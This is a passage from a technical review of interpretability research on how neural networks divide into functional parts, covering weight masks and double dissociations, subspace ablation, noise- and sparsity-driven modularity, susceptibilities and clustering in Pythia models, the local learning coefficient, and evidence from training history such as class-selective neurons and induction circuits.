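3. Keep or delete weights at random with these probabilities, run the network on one part of the task, and adjust the l values to improve its performance. A penalty on high values removes weights that the subtask does not need.
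4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above one half. This selection is the mask.
5. Invert the mask, deleting the selected weights and keeping all the others.

Deleting the selected weights from the full network is an important test because selecting weights can create an ability, as it did in Ramanujan and colleagues' random networks, instead of finding the part that the full network uses. If the deletion destroys the ability, the full network depended on at least some of those weights.

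In one experiment, a network received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to give the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM.

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except the mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| All except the mask for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but both modules perform addition, which an engineer would have implemented once and reused. A double dissociation therefore shows that two abilities depend on separate parts, but not that those parts do different kinds of work.

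Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply a pair of numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Addition and multiplication shared more weights near the input and output than in between. Across the two experiments, sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were alike. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have trouble routing different inputs to one shared part, because the weights that carry a number to that part also transform it.

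They found separable weights in image classifiers too. When they trained a mask on every class but one, accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

### Two functions in two neurons

A network can have separate functions without having separate neurons for them. Suppose that two functions produce independent answers a and b, each either 1 or −1. If neuron 1 carries a and neuron 2 carries b, removing a neuron harms one function. Now rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees:

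h₁ = (a + b)/√2, h₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later layers can still recover both answers exactly, since a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. But if neuron 1 is set to zero, the recovered values become (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. These are correct when a and b differ, but both are zero when a and b are equal. If the network guesses when they are equal, its accuracy on each function falls from 100% to 75%. Removing neuron 2 reduces accuracy by the same amount, so removing single neurons suggests that the functions are inseparable.

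The researcher can instead remove a direction. The direction (1, 1)/√2 carries a, and subtracting the activity along it leaves h₁ = b/√2 and h₂ = −b/√2. The recovered values are now 0 and b, so the first function falls to guessing and the second is still perfect. Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 does the reverse. The two functions were separate all along, but not along the axes that the neurons define. (This is not superposition.)

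Sometimes a rotation is not enough to separate two variables. If h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b, the directions that carry a and b are not perpendicular, and no pair of perpendicular directions separates them cleanly. A linear map that can also stretch and skew the space separates them, because h₁ − 0.75h₂ = a and 1.25h₂ = b.

### Unit, orthogonal and linear modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned these possibilities into three levels of modularity. At the unit level, each function has its own neurons. At the orthogonal level, the functions separate after a rotation. At the linear level, they separate after any reversible linear map that does not distort the space too much. In each case a matrix T divides the activations into three blocks:

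T h = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first two blocks, z_A and z_B, should carry functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. Saha and colleagues trained T, together with simple readouts, so that z_A was sufficient for task A and z_B for task B. They then ran the original network on new trials. At every time step they applied T, set one block to zero, applied the inverse of T and let the network continue.

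They measured the result with a double dissociation index:

D = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

Each drop is a loss of accuracy, and a negative result counts as zero. In the two-neuron example, removing neurons gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while removing directions gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

Saha and colleagues used recurrent networks of 256 units trained on the 11 tasks from Yang and colleagues' study. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with choosing the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that should have little in common. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative and can grow without limit. Others used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In softplus networks, 74% of units had a task variance above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in tanh networks. Yang and colleagues had concluded from results like these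 that tanh networks lack modules.

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For tanh networks, removing neurons chosen by task variance produced no double dissociation, and searching for a better choice of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The same networks showed a clear double dissociation after a rotation or a linear map. Softplus networks were modular even at the level of individual neurons. Their linear score is slightly lower than their orthogonal score, although every rotation is also a permitted linear map, so the search over linear maps cannot have found the best one.

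A second experiment used ten tanh networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Only the linear level gave a double dissociation, with an index of about 0.28. That is higher than it looks, because reducing the network to guessing would lower accuracy from 87% to 50%, giving an index of at most 0.37.

| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
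|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

The last row shows that both tasks also depend on activity outside their own blocks, so these networks consist of two separable parts and a remainder that both tasks share.

### Can the search create the separation?

Saha and colleagues adjusted the 65,536 entries of a matrix for 256 units to make each block sufficient for its task. Every 100 rounds they also estimated the double dissociation and saved the best version so far, so they partly selected the final matrix for separation. The linear level is also not very demanding geometrically, because a suitable map can turn any two non-parallel directions into separate coordinates. But the map does not change the network's own weights. If the network's later computation mixed the two blocks, removing one should still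 harm both tasks, and the test on new trials can detect this.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

- For each motion-and-colour network, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space as much as the trained map did. The index averaged 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps.
- They trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The index averaged 0.01.
- They tried to separate tasks that overlap, such as choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052.

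The random maps are a weak control because nobody optimised them. Shuffled answers control for the optimisation, but the network never computed those answers, so there was nothing to separate. The overlapping tasks are the best evidence because they are real tasks that the network performs well, and the same search failed to separate them. Running the search on a network known to mix two unrelated tasks would be a more direct test, but Saha and colleagues did not do this.

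Saha and colleagues' evidence from vision and language models is weaker. They write in the abstract that content and style in images, and syntax and meaning in sentences, can be separated "under subspace ablation". But their experiments on these models, including those in the appendix, test retrieval. They call some of the controls in the appendix ablations, but these vary the method and remove nothing from a running model. For images, they trained a map on pictures of the same scene in different artistic styles and of different scenes in the same style. They then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style, and whether those in the content block shared its content.

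In Swin-Base, an image model, an image's neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 when the blocks were made of neurons. ResNets showed little separation at any level. The language models' results resembled Swin-Base's, and random labels gave chance results in Swin-Base, so the information seems to be separable in many models.

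It is still unclear whether the models use the content block separately. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted each signal. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its signal, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that the natural next step for vision models is to remove the content block and see whether only object recognition suffers.

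### Changing goals and the cost of connections

The two-neuron network gives the same answers before and after rotation, so the task alone does not favour keeping the functions in separate neurons. If modules form, something else must penalise mixing the functions.

One possible explanation for modules, proposed by Kashtan and Alon in 2005, is that they evolve when successive goals combine the same subproblems in different ways. Suppose that a circuit must first report whether the inputs differ within both of two pairs, and later whether they differ within at least one. A circuit with a separate part for each pair has to change only the final step, while one without separate parts may need rebuilding. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report that simulations of logic circuits and RNA molecules support the idea,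 and that such changing goals can greatly speed up evolution. They then show how this works in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Changing goals do not always increase modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose target kept alternating. Their modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target genes alternated.

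Another possible cause of modularity is selection for fewer connections. Clune and colleagues evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel retina. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, selection for performance alone produced networks without modules, even though the problem divides in two. Modules evolved when selection also favoured fewer connections. Sparse connections may also strengthen other causes of modularity. In the gene networks of *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, selection for two targets increased modularity more when connections were sparse or random disturbances were frequent.

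### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether noise can separate functions in networks trained by gradient descent. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output had to be a different random function of one input, so the ideal network would consist of four separate channels. During training, they added noise to each neuron with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity.

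With α = 0, the noise was the same for every neuron and no modules formed. With α = 1 or 2, the noise grew with activity and the neurons divided into four groups, each connected to one input. The noise adds an error of about

σ² Σ w² |h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise, w is an outgoing weight, h is the activity of the neuron it comes from, and the sum runs over all such weights. The two-neuron example shows why α matters. Suppose for simplicity that only the first function is active, with a = 1 and b = 0. The activities are 1 and 0 if the functions have separate neurons, and about 0.71 and 0.71 if they are rotated. Each neuron's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both arrangements, which leaves these errors, in units of σ²:

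| Noise | Separate neurons | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Variance proportional to activity (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Variance proportional to activity squared (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

There is a reason to separate the functions when noise is proportional to activity, but not when it is constant. The last row is a tie because this example is linear. Qian and colleagues likewise found no modules in a linear network with α = 2, but modules did form in networks whose neurons respond only weakly to negative inputs.

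They also left out the noise and added the error term directly to the loss, which again produced modules. The effect was weaker with tanh, which is almost linear for small inputs. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that softplus networks have modules at the unit level and tanh networks do not. Dropout also produced modules, because the disturbance it causes grows with a neuron's activity. That may be why dropout increased clustering in Filan and colleagues' networks.

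When the task required the network to mix two of the inputs before applying the four functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the mixing came last, only the final layer was mixed. So the modules followed the structure of the task closely, at least in this small network.

Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the answers less accurate, and the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that an output does not depend on some input, a network needs examples that lie close together in every input dimension. If one dimension requires 10 examples, four dimensions require on the order of 10,000.

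### Sparsity

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on pairs of seven-digit binary numbers. Each network had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. They added a penalty on Σ|w|^γ, which pushes many weights to nearly zero when γ is 1 or less, but mainly shrinks large weights when γ is 2. They trained 30 networks for each setting.

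To find the parts, they silenced one weight at a time and measured how much each of the five answers changed. For each rule, they then kept only the most important weights, no more than a quarter of each layer, silenced the rest together, and tested what the network could still do. It could still largely perform that rule but did worse on the others. These subnetworks were small and specialised with γ = 0.5 or 1, but with γ = 2 they were much larger and performed their own rule less well.

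Shi and colleagues measured specialisation with a score that is higher when each weight matters mainly for one rule. Specialisation was greatest near the output. With γ = 1, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer remained comparatively unspecialised. The researchers suggest that early layers compute things that several rules need.

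Qian and colleagues also tried a penalty with γ = 1. They looked for groups of neurons with separate inputs and found no clear modules. Shi and colleagues instead looked for sets of weights that suffice for a rule, and they allowed those sets to overlap. Sparsity may therefore concentrate each function in fewer weights without dividing the neurons into separate groups.

Shi and colleagues also connected the extracted parts in new ways, passing the output of the addition part to the multiplication part to compute a(a + b) without retraining. With strong penalties, this worked about as well as the full network or better. It also worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger. This is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks fail to reuse their parts, because here the researchers chose the order of the parts and rounded each intermediate result to clean binary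 digits before passing it on.

A researcher can also impose the division. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, designated groups of neurons in advance and penalised any information they shared. The groups came to do different jobs, such as remembering different bits, although their connections separated only moderately. Training determined what each group did but not the division into groups, which matters for whether such modules count as self-organised.

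## What can be inferred from a network's response to small disturbances?

Removing part of a network is a drastic test, and the researcher usually has to choose beforehand which functions to check. Physicists can study a material without breaking it by applying a weak magnetic field, or shining light of many frequencies on it, and inferring its internal structure from how strongly it responds to each. Biologists similarly measure the activity of thousands of genes under many conditions and look for genes whose activity rises and falls together. Such genes often take part in the same process, although they may only share a common cause.

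Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. The disturbance is a slight change in the data, such as giving one token in one context a little more weight. The response is the change in how strongly the loss depends on the weights of one component. Researchers measure this response for many tokens and components, then look for components whose responses vary together. Baker and colleagues prove that the response equals a covariance, which they can estimate by disturbing the weights of the existing network, so they don't have to retrain it for each change in the data.

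### Susceptibilities

Let x be a stretch of text and y the token that follows it. The susceptibility of a component C to this pair is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

- ℓ_xy(w) is the loss on token y after x when the network has weights w.
- L(w) is the average loss over all the data.
- φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*) is the rise in average loss when only the weights of C move away from their trained values w*.
- Cov is the covariance over weight settings near w*. For two quantities a and b it is the average of ab minus the average of a times the average of b, so it is positive when they tend to be high together.

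Some nearby settings count for more than others. The probability of a setting w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term makes high-loss settings rare, and nβ sets how rare. The second term keeps w close to w*, and γ sets how close.

If the disturbances of C that raise the average loss raise the loss on y even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. C then probably helps to predict y after x, which Baker and colleagues call "expression". If the same disturbances make y more probable, the susceptibility is positive and C probably works against y, which they call "suppression". The second label can be too strong, because the formula compares each token with the average, so a token whose loss rises by less than the average also gets a positive susceptibility.

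A sampling method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics supplies the nearby weight settings:

1. Start from the trained weights and choose a component.
2. Move the component's weights a small step that reduces the loss on a random batch of text, pull them slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
3. Repeat this many times. At each recorded setting, note the average loss and the loss on every token of interest.
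4. Start again from w* for further runs. Baker and colleagues used four runs of 100 recorded settings for each component.
5. Compute the covariance from the recorded values and reverse its sign.

Step 5 uses the average of ℓ_xy − L from separate runs in which all the network's weights move. All components therefore share the same average for a given token, which may make them look more alike than a pure covariance would.

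### Three tokens and two heads

Suppose the data contain only three tokens in context: "sat" in a repeated phrase, and the word endings "-ing" and "-tion". Suppose also that the network has two heads, A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, each head has two equally likely settings, its trained weights and one disturbed version. The covariance of two quantities is then a quarter of the product of their changes between the two settings.

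Disturbing head A changes the three losses by +1.2, −0.4 and −0.2, so the average loss rises by 0.2. The susceptibility of head A to "sat" is −¼ × 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.2) = −0.05. The same calculation gives the other values.

| Token | Change in loss, A disturbed | χ for A | Change in loss, B disturbed | χ for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | +1.2 | −0.05 | −0.7 | +0.02 |
| -ing | −0.4 | +0.03 | +0.5 | −0.01 |
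| -tion | −0.2 | +0.02 | +0.5 | −0.01 |
| Average | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |

Head A helps with the repeated phrase, while head B helps with word endings and works against the repetition. The two χ columns have a correlation of −0.99. When both are scaled to the same spread, a single pattern with opposite signs for the two heads accounts for 99.7% of the variation. Three tokens are far too few to support a conclusion about the heads, but the same pattern across thousands of tokens would be evidence that they have opposing roles.

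### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tried the method on a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no blocks of neurons. Earlier ablation experiments had identified five heads as its induction circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, including code, court opinions and scientific papers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a table, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

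The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second pattern separated repeated sequences from word endings. It also distinguished the five heads in the induction circuit, which tended to express repeated sequences, from the other eleven, which tended to suppress them.

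This is an impressive match. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so choosing a division uniformly at random in each layer would pick out the right five heads about once in 16,000 tries. The division also appeared in all four copies of the model trained from different seeds. But the second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so someone who didn't already know the circuit might have dismissed it as noise. The third pattern was related to closing brackets, but it was a weaker match for the heads known to handle them.

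The method groups heads without explaining how they work together. A researcher could not tell from the table, for example, that one head copies information about the preceding token and another uses it. For the heads and texts that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility for a head was almost uncorrelated with the change in the token's loss when they removed that head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities add information, but it also means that ablation does not confirm the values for individual tokens.

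### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They used 780,000 pairs of a context and its next token, 60,000 from each of 13 collections of text. For each pair, they computed a list of 32 susceptibilities, one per component. They then subtracted each list's average from its entries to remove the response that all components share, and looked for groups of pairs with similar lists.

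They linked each pair to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer pairs. The quality of a group depends on its conductance, the share of its members' link strength that leaves the group. Filan and colleagues added up this quantity over clusters of neurons to get the normalised cut, and here too a low value is better. To find well-separated groups, Gordon and colleagues repeated four steps:

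1. Pick a random pair as the starting point.
2. Rank the other pairs by how often a random walk along the links visits them, if it jumps back to the start from time to time.
3. Go down the ranking and find the cut-off that gives the lowest conductance.
4. Keep the group if it has at least 20 members and leaves out at least 1% of the pairs the walk reached. Set those pairs aside and start again.

Clustering the pairs produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 members, and roughly a third of the pairs belonged to no cluster. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Others group different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels and the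 researchers checked them. They found that in most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

These clusters group tokens in context, whereas the earlier analysis grouped the heads themselves. They are evidence that the network's components respond differently to two uses of an asterisk, but they don't identify a part that handles each use, and the network need not have 510 such parts.

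### Modes of the data

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by what they call modes of the data. A mode links a pattern in contexts to a pattern in what follows them. Their simplest example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first and a new line always follows the second. Either may follow the third, and here the two are equally likely:

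| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| New line | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into two modes. The first involves all three contexts and both continuations equally, and represents the rule that either a capitalised word or a new line follows a full stop. The second mode contrasts the first two contexts with each other, and a capitalised word with a new line. The third context has zero weight in this mode because it doesn't indicate which continuation to expect.

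Real text has a vast number of modes. The susceptibility of a component to a pair xy is then a sum over them:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

Here α labels a pattern in contexts and β a pattern in continuations. The number s_αβ(xy), which depends only on the text, measures how well the pair xy fits both patterns. The number χ_αβ is the component's response to that combination of patterns, and it also depends on the network. The constant χ̄ makes the average susceptibility zero.

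Two pairs that fit the same modes to the same degree therefore have similar susceptibilities, and they should form a cluster if the network also responds strongly to those modes. If the network has not learned the difference between a capitalised word and a new line, its response to the mode that distinguishes them is close to zero, and pairs that differ only in that respect have similar susceptibilities. The equation makes this explanation plausible, but nobody can compute the modes of real text, since that would require the true probability of every continuation in every context, so whether a given cluster corresponds to one mode remains a guess.

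### Matches with sparse autoencoders and larger models

As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on the final token in at least 80% of the contexts they sampled from it. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Almost all the matching features were unusually active in fewer than 5% of contexts from other clusters.

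A match can be fairly loose. Several clusters contain only one token, such as the comma in lists of email addresses, so a feature that responds to commas in general could match that cluster. The researchers also had about 98,000 features across three layers to choose from.

The unmatched half is harder to interpret. The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, because none were available for Pythia-14M, so some features may differ between the two. Gordon and colleagues point out that their method puts each pair in at most one cluster, while several features are usually active on the same token. If a cluster's members share a mixture of modes, an autoencoder might divide that mixture among several features, none of which reaches 80%. Some unmatched clusters could reflect how the weights compute a prediction, which a list of active features leaves out, and others could be accidents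 of the clustering. Training an autoencoder on Pythia-14M would rule out only the first of these explanations, the difference between models.

The clusters also persisted in larger models. The researchers recomputed susceptibilities for the same pairs in five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In all five, the original clusters had conductances well below 1, while random groups of pairs had conductances of about 1. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the smallest model. But all these models learned from the same text, so the clusters may reflect the data, and the result does not show that the larger models have the same internal parts. When the researchers searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that more modes blur the boundaries.

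### A prediction tested by retraining

Stronger support for susceptibilities comes from using them to predict something new. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to fill in a 16-by-16 grid of squares, each occupied or empty. In every training example, a connected path of occupied squares ran from the bottom to the top. The researchers generated grids with different values of h, the chance that each square was occupied, then discarded those without such a path.

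A square is critical if leaving it empty would make a path impossible. Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the loss on critical squares contributed to the network's susceptibility to h, and from this they predicted that the network would learn about paths more easily from examples with a low h. They then retrained it on data that favoured either low or high values of h, and the networks that saw a larger share of sparse grids did learn to produce connected paths sooner.

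A person might have guessed this, since a sparse grid has fewer alternative paths, but the experiment could still have contradicted the prediction. However, it tested the response of the whole network, so it doesn't show that susceptibilities identify the network's parts.

### The local learning coefficient

Susceptibilities are closely related to a measure of how much freedom the weights have. Consider all the weight settings near w* whose loss is less than ε above its minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this set. Leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

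V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Two weights, u and v, are enough to show how it works:

| Rise in loss | Settings with a rise below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc with area πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip with width proportional to √ε | ½ |
| u⁴ + v² | A stretched oval | ¾ |

Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10. In the second row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. In general, a direction adds ½ to λ if the loss rises as the square of the distance along it, ¼ if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays constant.

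Researchers estimate the learning coefficient λ by sampling nearby weight settings, as they do for susceptibilities. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, or nβ times the average of φ_C if only the weights of component C move. A susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which a component's learning coefficient changes when the data shift.

### How far the samplers moved the weights

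All these estimates are supposed to describe the network close to its trained weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual sampling method does not stay there in the model Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the typical weight ended about three or seven times its usual size away from its starting value, depending on the step size. None of the runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same.

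Ji and colleagues had used another group of settings for a large survey. With those settings, the whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 that random guessing among its 50,304 tokens would give. They could hold the weights in place only by pulling them back so strongly that the loss had almost no influence on where the weights went, and the samples then contained little except random noise.

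Baker and colleagues measured this in their own runs, and it may not apply equally to the smaller models. They used γ = 300, which lets a weight that hardly affects the loss drift by about 1/√300 ≈ 0.06. Whether that drift is large depends on the size of the weights in their model.

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the loss influenced their samples by leaving it out of the sampling, so that only random noise disturbed the weights. They found 288 clusters instead of 510, and opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. The loss therefore did influence the original samples, although those samples could still have been far from the trained weights. The 288 clusters also suggest that random noise alone reveals much of the grouping.

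Ji and colleagues drew small random disturbances to the weights and checked that each left the model's predictions almost unchanged. For disturbances this small, the change in predictions grows almost exactly with the square of the disturbance's size. The Fisher trace measures how fast it grows on average over random directions. If a component has a high Fisher trace, its weights cannot move far without changing the model's predictions.

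### Loss geometry and a bracket circuit

If the geometry of the loss reflects a network's working parts, the components that matter most for a task should be the most tightly constrained. Ji and colleagues tested this on bracket matching, where the model must close the most recently opened bracket. Pythia-1B does this only moderately well. With four types of bracket, it ranked the correct closing bracket first 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed.

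The researchers first identified a circuit without using any geometry. It contains 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of neurons). Some of these 26 keep a record of which brackets are open. When the researchers removed the directions that carry this record, accuracy on new examples fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the evidence for the circuit is good.

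They then measured all 144 components at 154 checkpoints to test whether a component's geometry changed when the effect of ablating it changed. For each component, they ranked the changes in both between consecutive checkpoints, removed what could be predicted from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and correlated what remained. In this partial rank correlation, 1 means the two sets of changes have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

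The median over components was 0.51 for the Fisher trace. This looks like substantial agreement, but Ji and colleagues also compared each component's geometry with the median ablation effect across the whole model.

| Measure of geometry | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the model's median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Approximate count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
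| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace followed the model's general trend almost as well as it followed the component itself, so most of the 0.51 reflects changes that happened across the whole model at about the same time. Some of it is specific to individual components, because for 82% of them the trace matched the component's own ablation effect better than it typically matched another component's.

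The other two measures are more specific, but each has a weakness. The count of constrained directions had a correlation of only 0.09 for the 26 components of the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the rest, so it is least informative about the parts whose roles are best established. Ji and colleagues explain that these components gain influence along directions the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged. The third measure agrees almost perfectly with ablation, but this is weak evidence that geometry provides an independent way to find parts, because reducing a component's output slightly is a mild form of ablation.

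At the final checkpoint, the estimated learning coefficient ranked the components in much the same order as ablation did (correlation 0.64). Its ranking was nearly identical to the Fisher trace's (0.997), so under these conditions it added almost nothing to a simple measure of steepness. On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16. That test had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect the geometry to identify the right components in ordinary use.

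Measuring the eight attention heads in the first layer one at a time would have missed how much the model depends on them as a group. Removing all eight did far more damage than the separate effects of removing each one would suggest. Their combined learning coefficient was 3.90, less than the 4.14 total of their separate coefficients, so the heads share some of their constraints. The strip in the earlier table would produce the same kind of gap, because u and v each have a coefficient of ½ when the other is fixed, but only ½ together. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of their separate ablation effects through training (0.71), but not the effect of removing them all (0.03).

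## What does the history of training reveal that the finished network does not?

Most of the methods described so far start from a fully trained network. Naomi Saphra argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that explanations drawn only from the finished network may be just-so stories, which give a trait a plausible purpose without evidence of how it arose. A structure in a network might have lost its function, like the human tailbone. It might also be a side effect of training, or have mattered only because something else later developed from it.

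Saphra gives the example of some language models in which words closely linked by a sentence's grammar have similar internal representations. This suggests that the models work out the sentence's structure, but words such as "football" and "match" could also have similar representations simply because they often occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible because such models learn relations between nearby words first, and learn long-distance relations more easily when these build on short, familiar phrases.

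### Neurons that respond to one class

Her best-known example is an image classifier with neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, she suggests that these neurons may be vestigial, meaning that they developed early in training but are not important to the finished network. Two sets of experiments are relevant to this suggestion.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured a neuron's selectivity as

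S = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They added a penalty on the average selectivity to the loss, so that training itself discouraged such neurons. In one classifier, this raised accuracy on new images by over 2%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 at no cost, and by a factor of about 20 at a cost of about 2%. Selectivity did not seem to have moved into directions spread across several neurons either, so these networks largely managed without it.

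Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied why these neurons form at all by following a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 passes over its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last group of layers. Removing the most selective neurons from these earlier layers generally did more damage early in training than later. Strongly penalising selectivity from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass.

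Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the finished network are left over from a time when the network needed them. The evidence that they matter less later is good, but the evidence that the network needed them to learn is weaker. A penalty on selectivity one-twentieth as strong made little difference, and strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few passes also did harm, so perhaps any large disturbance at that stage is harmful. When the researchers switched the penalty off after a few passes, the network slowly recovered.

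### What the finished network can settle

One could reply to Saphra that a researcher can establish a mechanism by intervening on the finished network, whatever the mechanism's origin. If disabling a part destroys an ability, the network depends on that part now, even if the part first developed for another reason. Saphra accepts much of this, writing that causal claims require interventions and that people knew eyes see without knowing how eyes evolved.

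She objects that interventions can mislead. A neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that disabling it does damage for reasons the researcher has not imagined. The intervention may also put the network into a state it never encounters in normal use. She thinks timing can help, because a structure and the function it supports should arise together. In one language model trained to fill in missing words, an internal structure developed just before the model rapidly improved at some difficult points of grammar.

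Both problems are real, but timing alone doesn't solve them, since two things can arise together because of a common cause. Interventions on the finished ResNet-50 already suggested that the most selective neurons in its earlier layers were unimportant, because removing them did less damage than removing random ones. These neurons therefore don't show that interventions on finished networks fail, but the training history was necessary to explain why they were there.

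Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, separates the question of how a model computes its output from the question of how its algorithms emerge and change. The case of the selective neurons requires a finer division:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the finished network depend on this part? | Disabling the part after training |
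| When did the part form, and what formed before it? | Checkpoints from one training run |
| Did the network need the part in order to learn? | Preventing the part from forming |
| Would the part form again? | Further runs with different seeds |

### The formation of the induction circuit

Olsson and colleagues used several of these kinds of evidence to study the induction circuit. They examined 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for large models.

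Before this change, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than the loss on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, and the gap stayed about that size for the rest of training. Since the loss is −log p, a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct 500th token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. The final gap was much the same for models of very different sizes.

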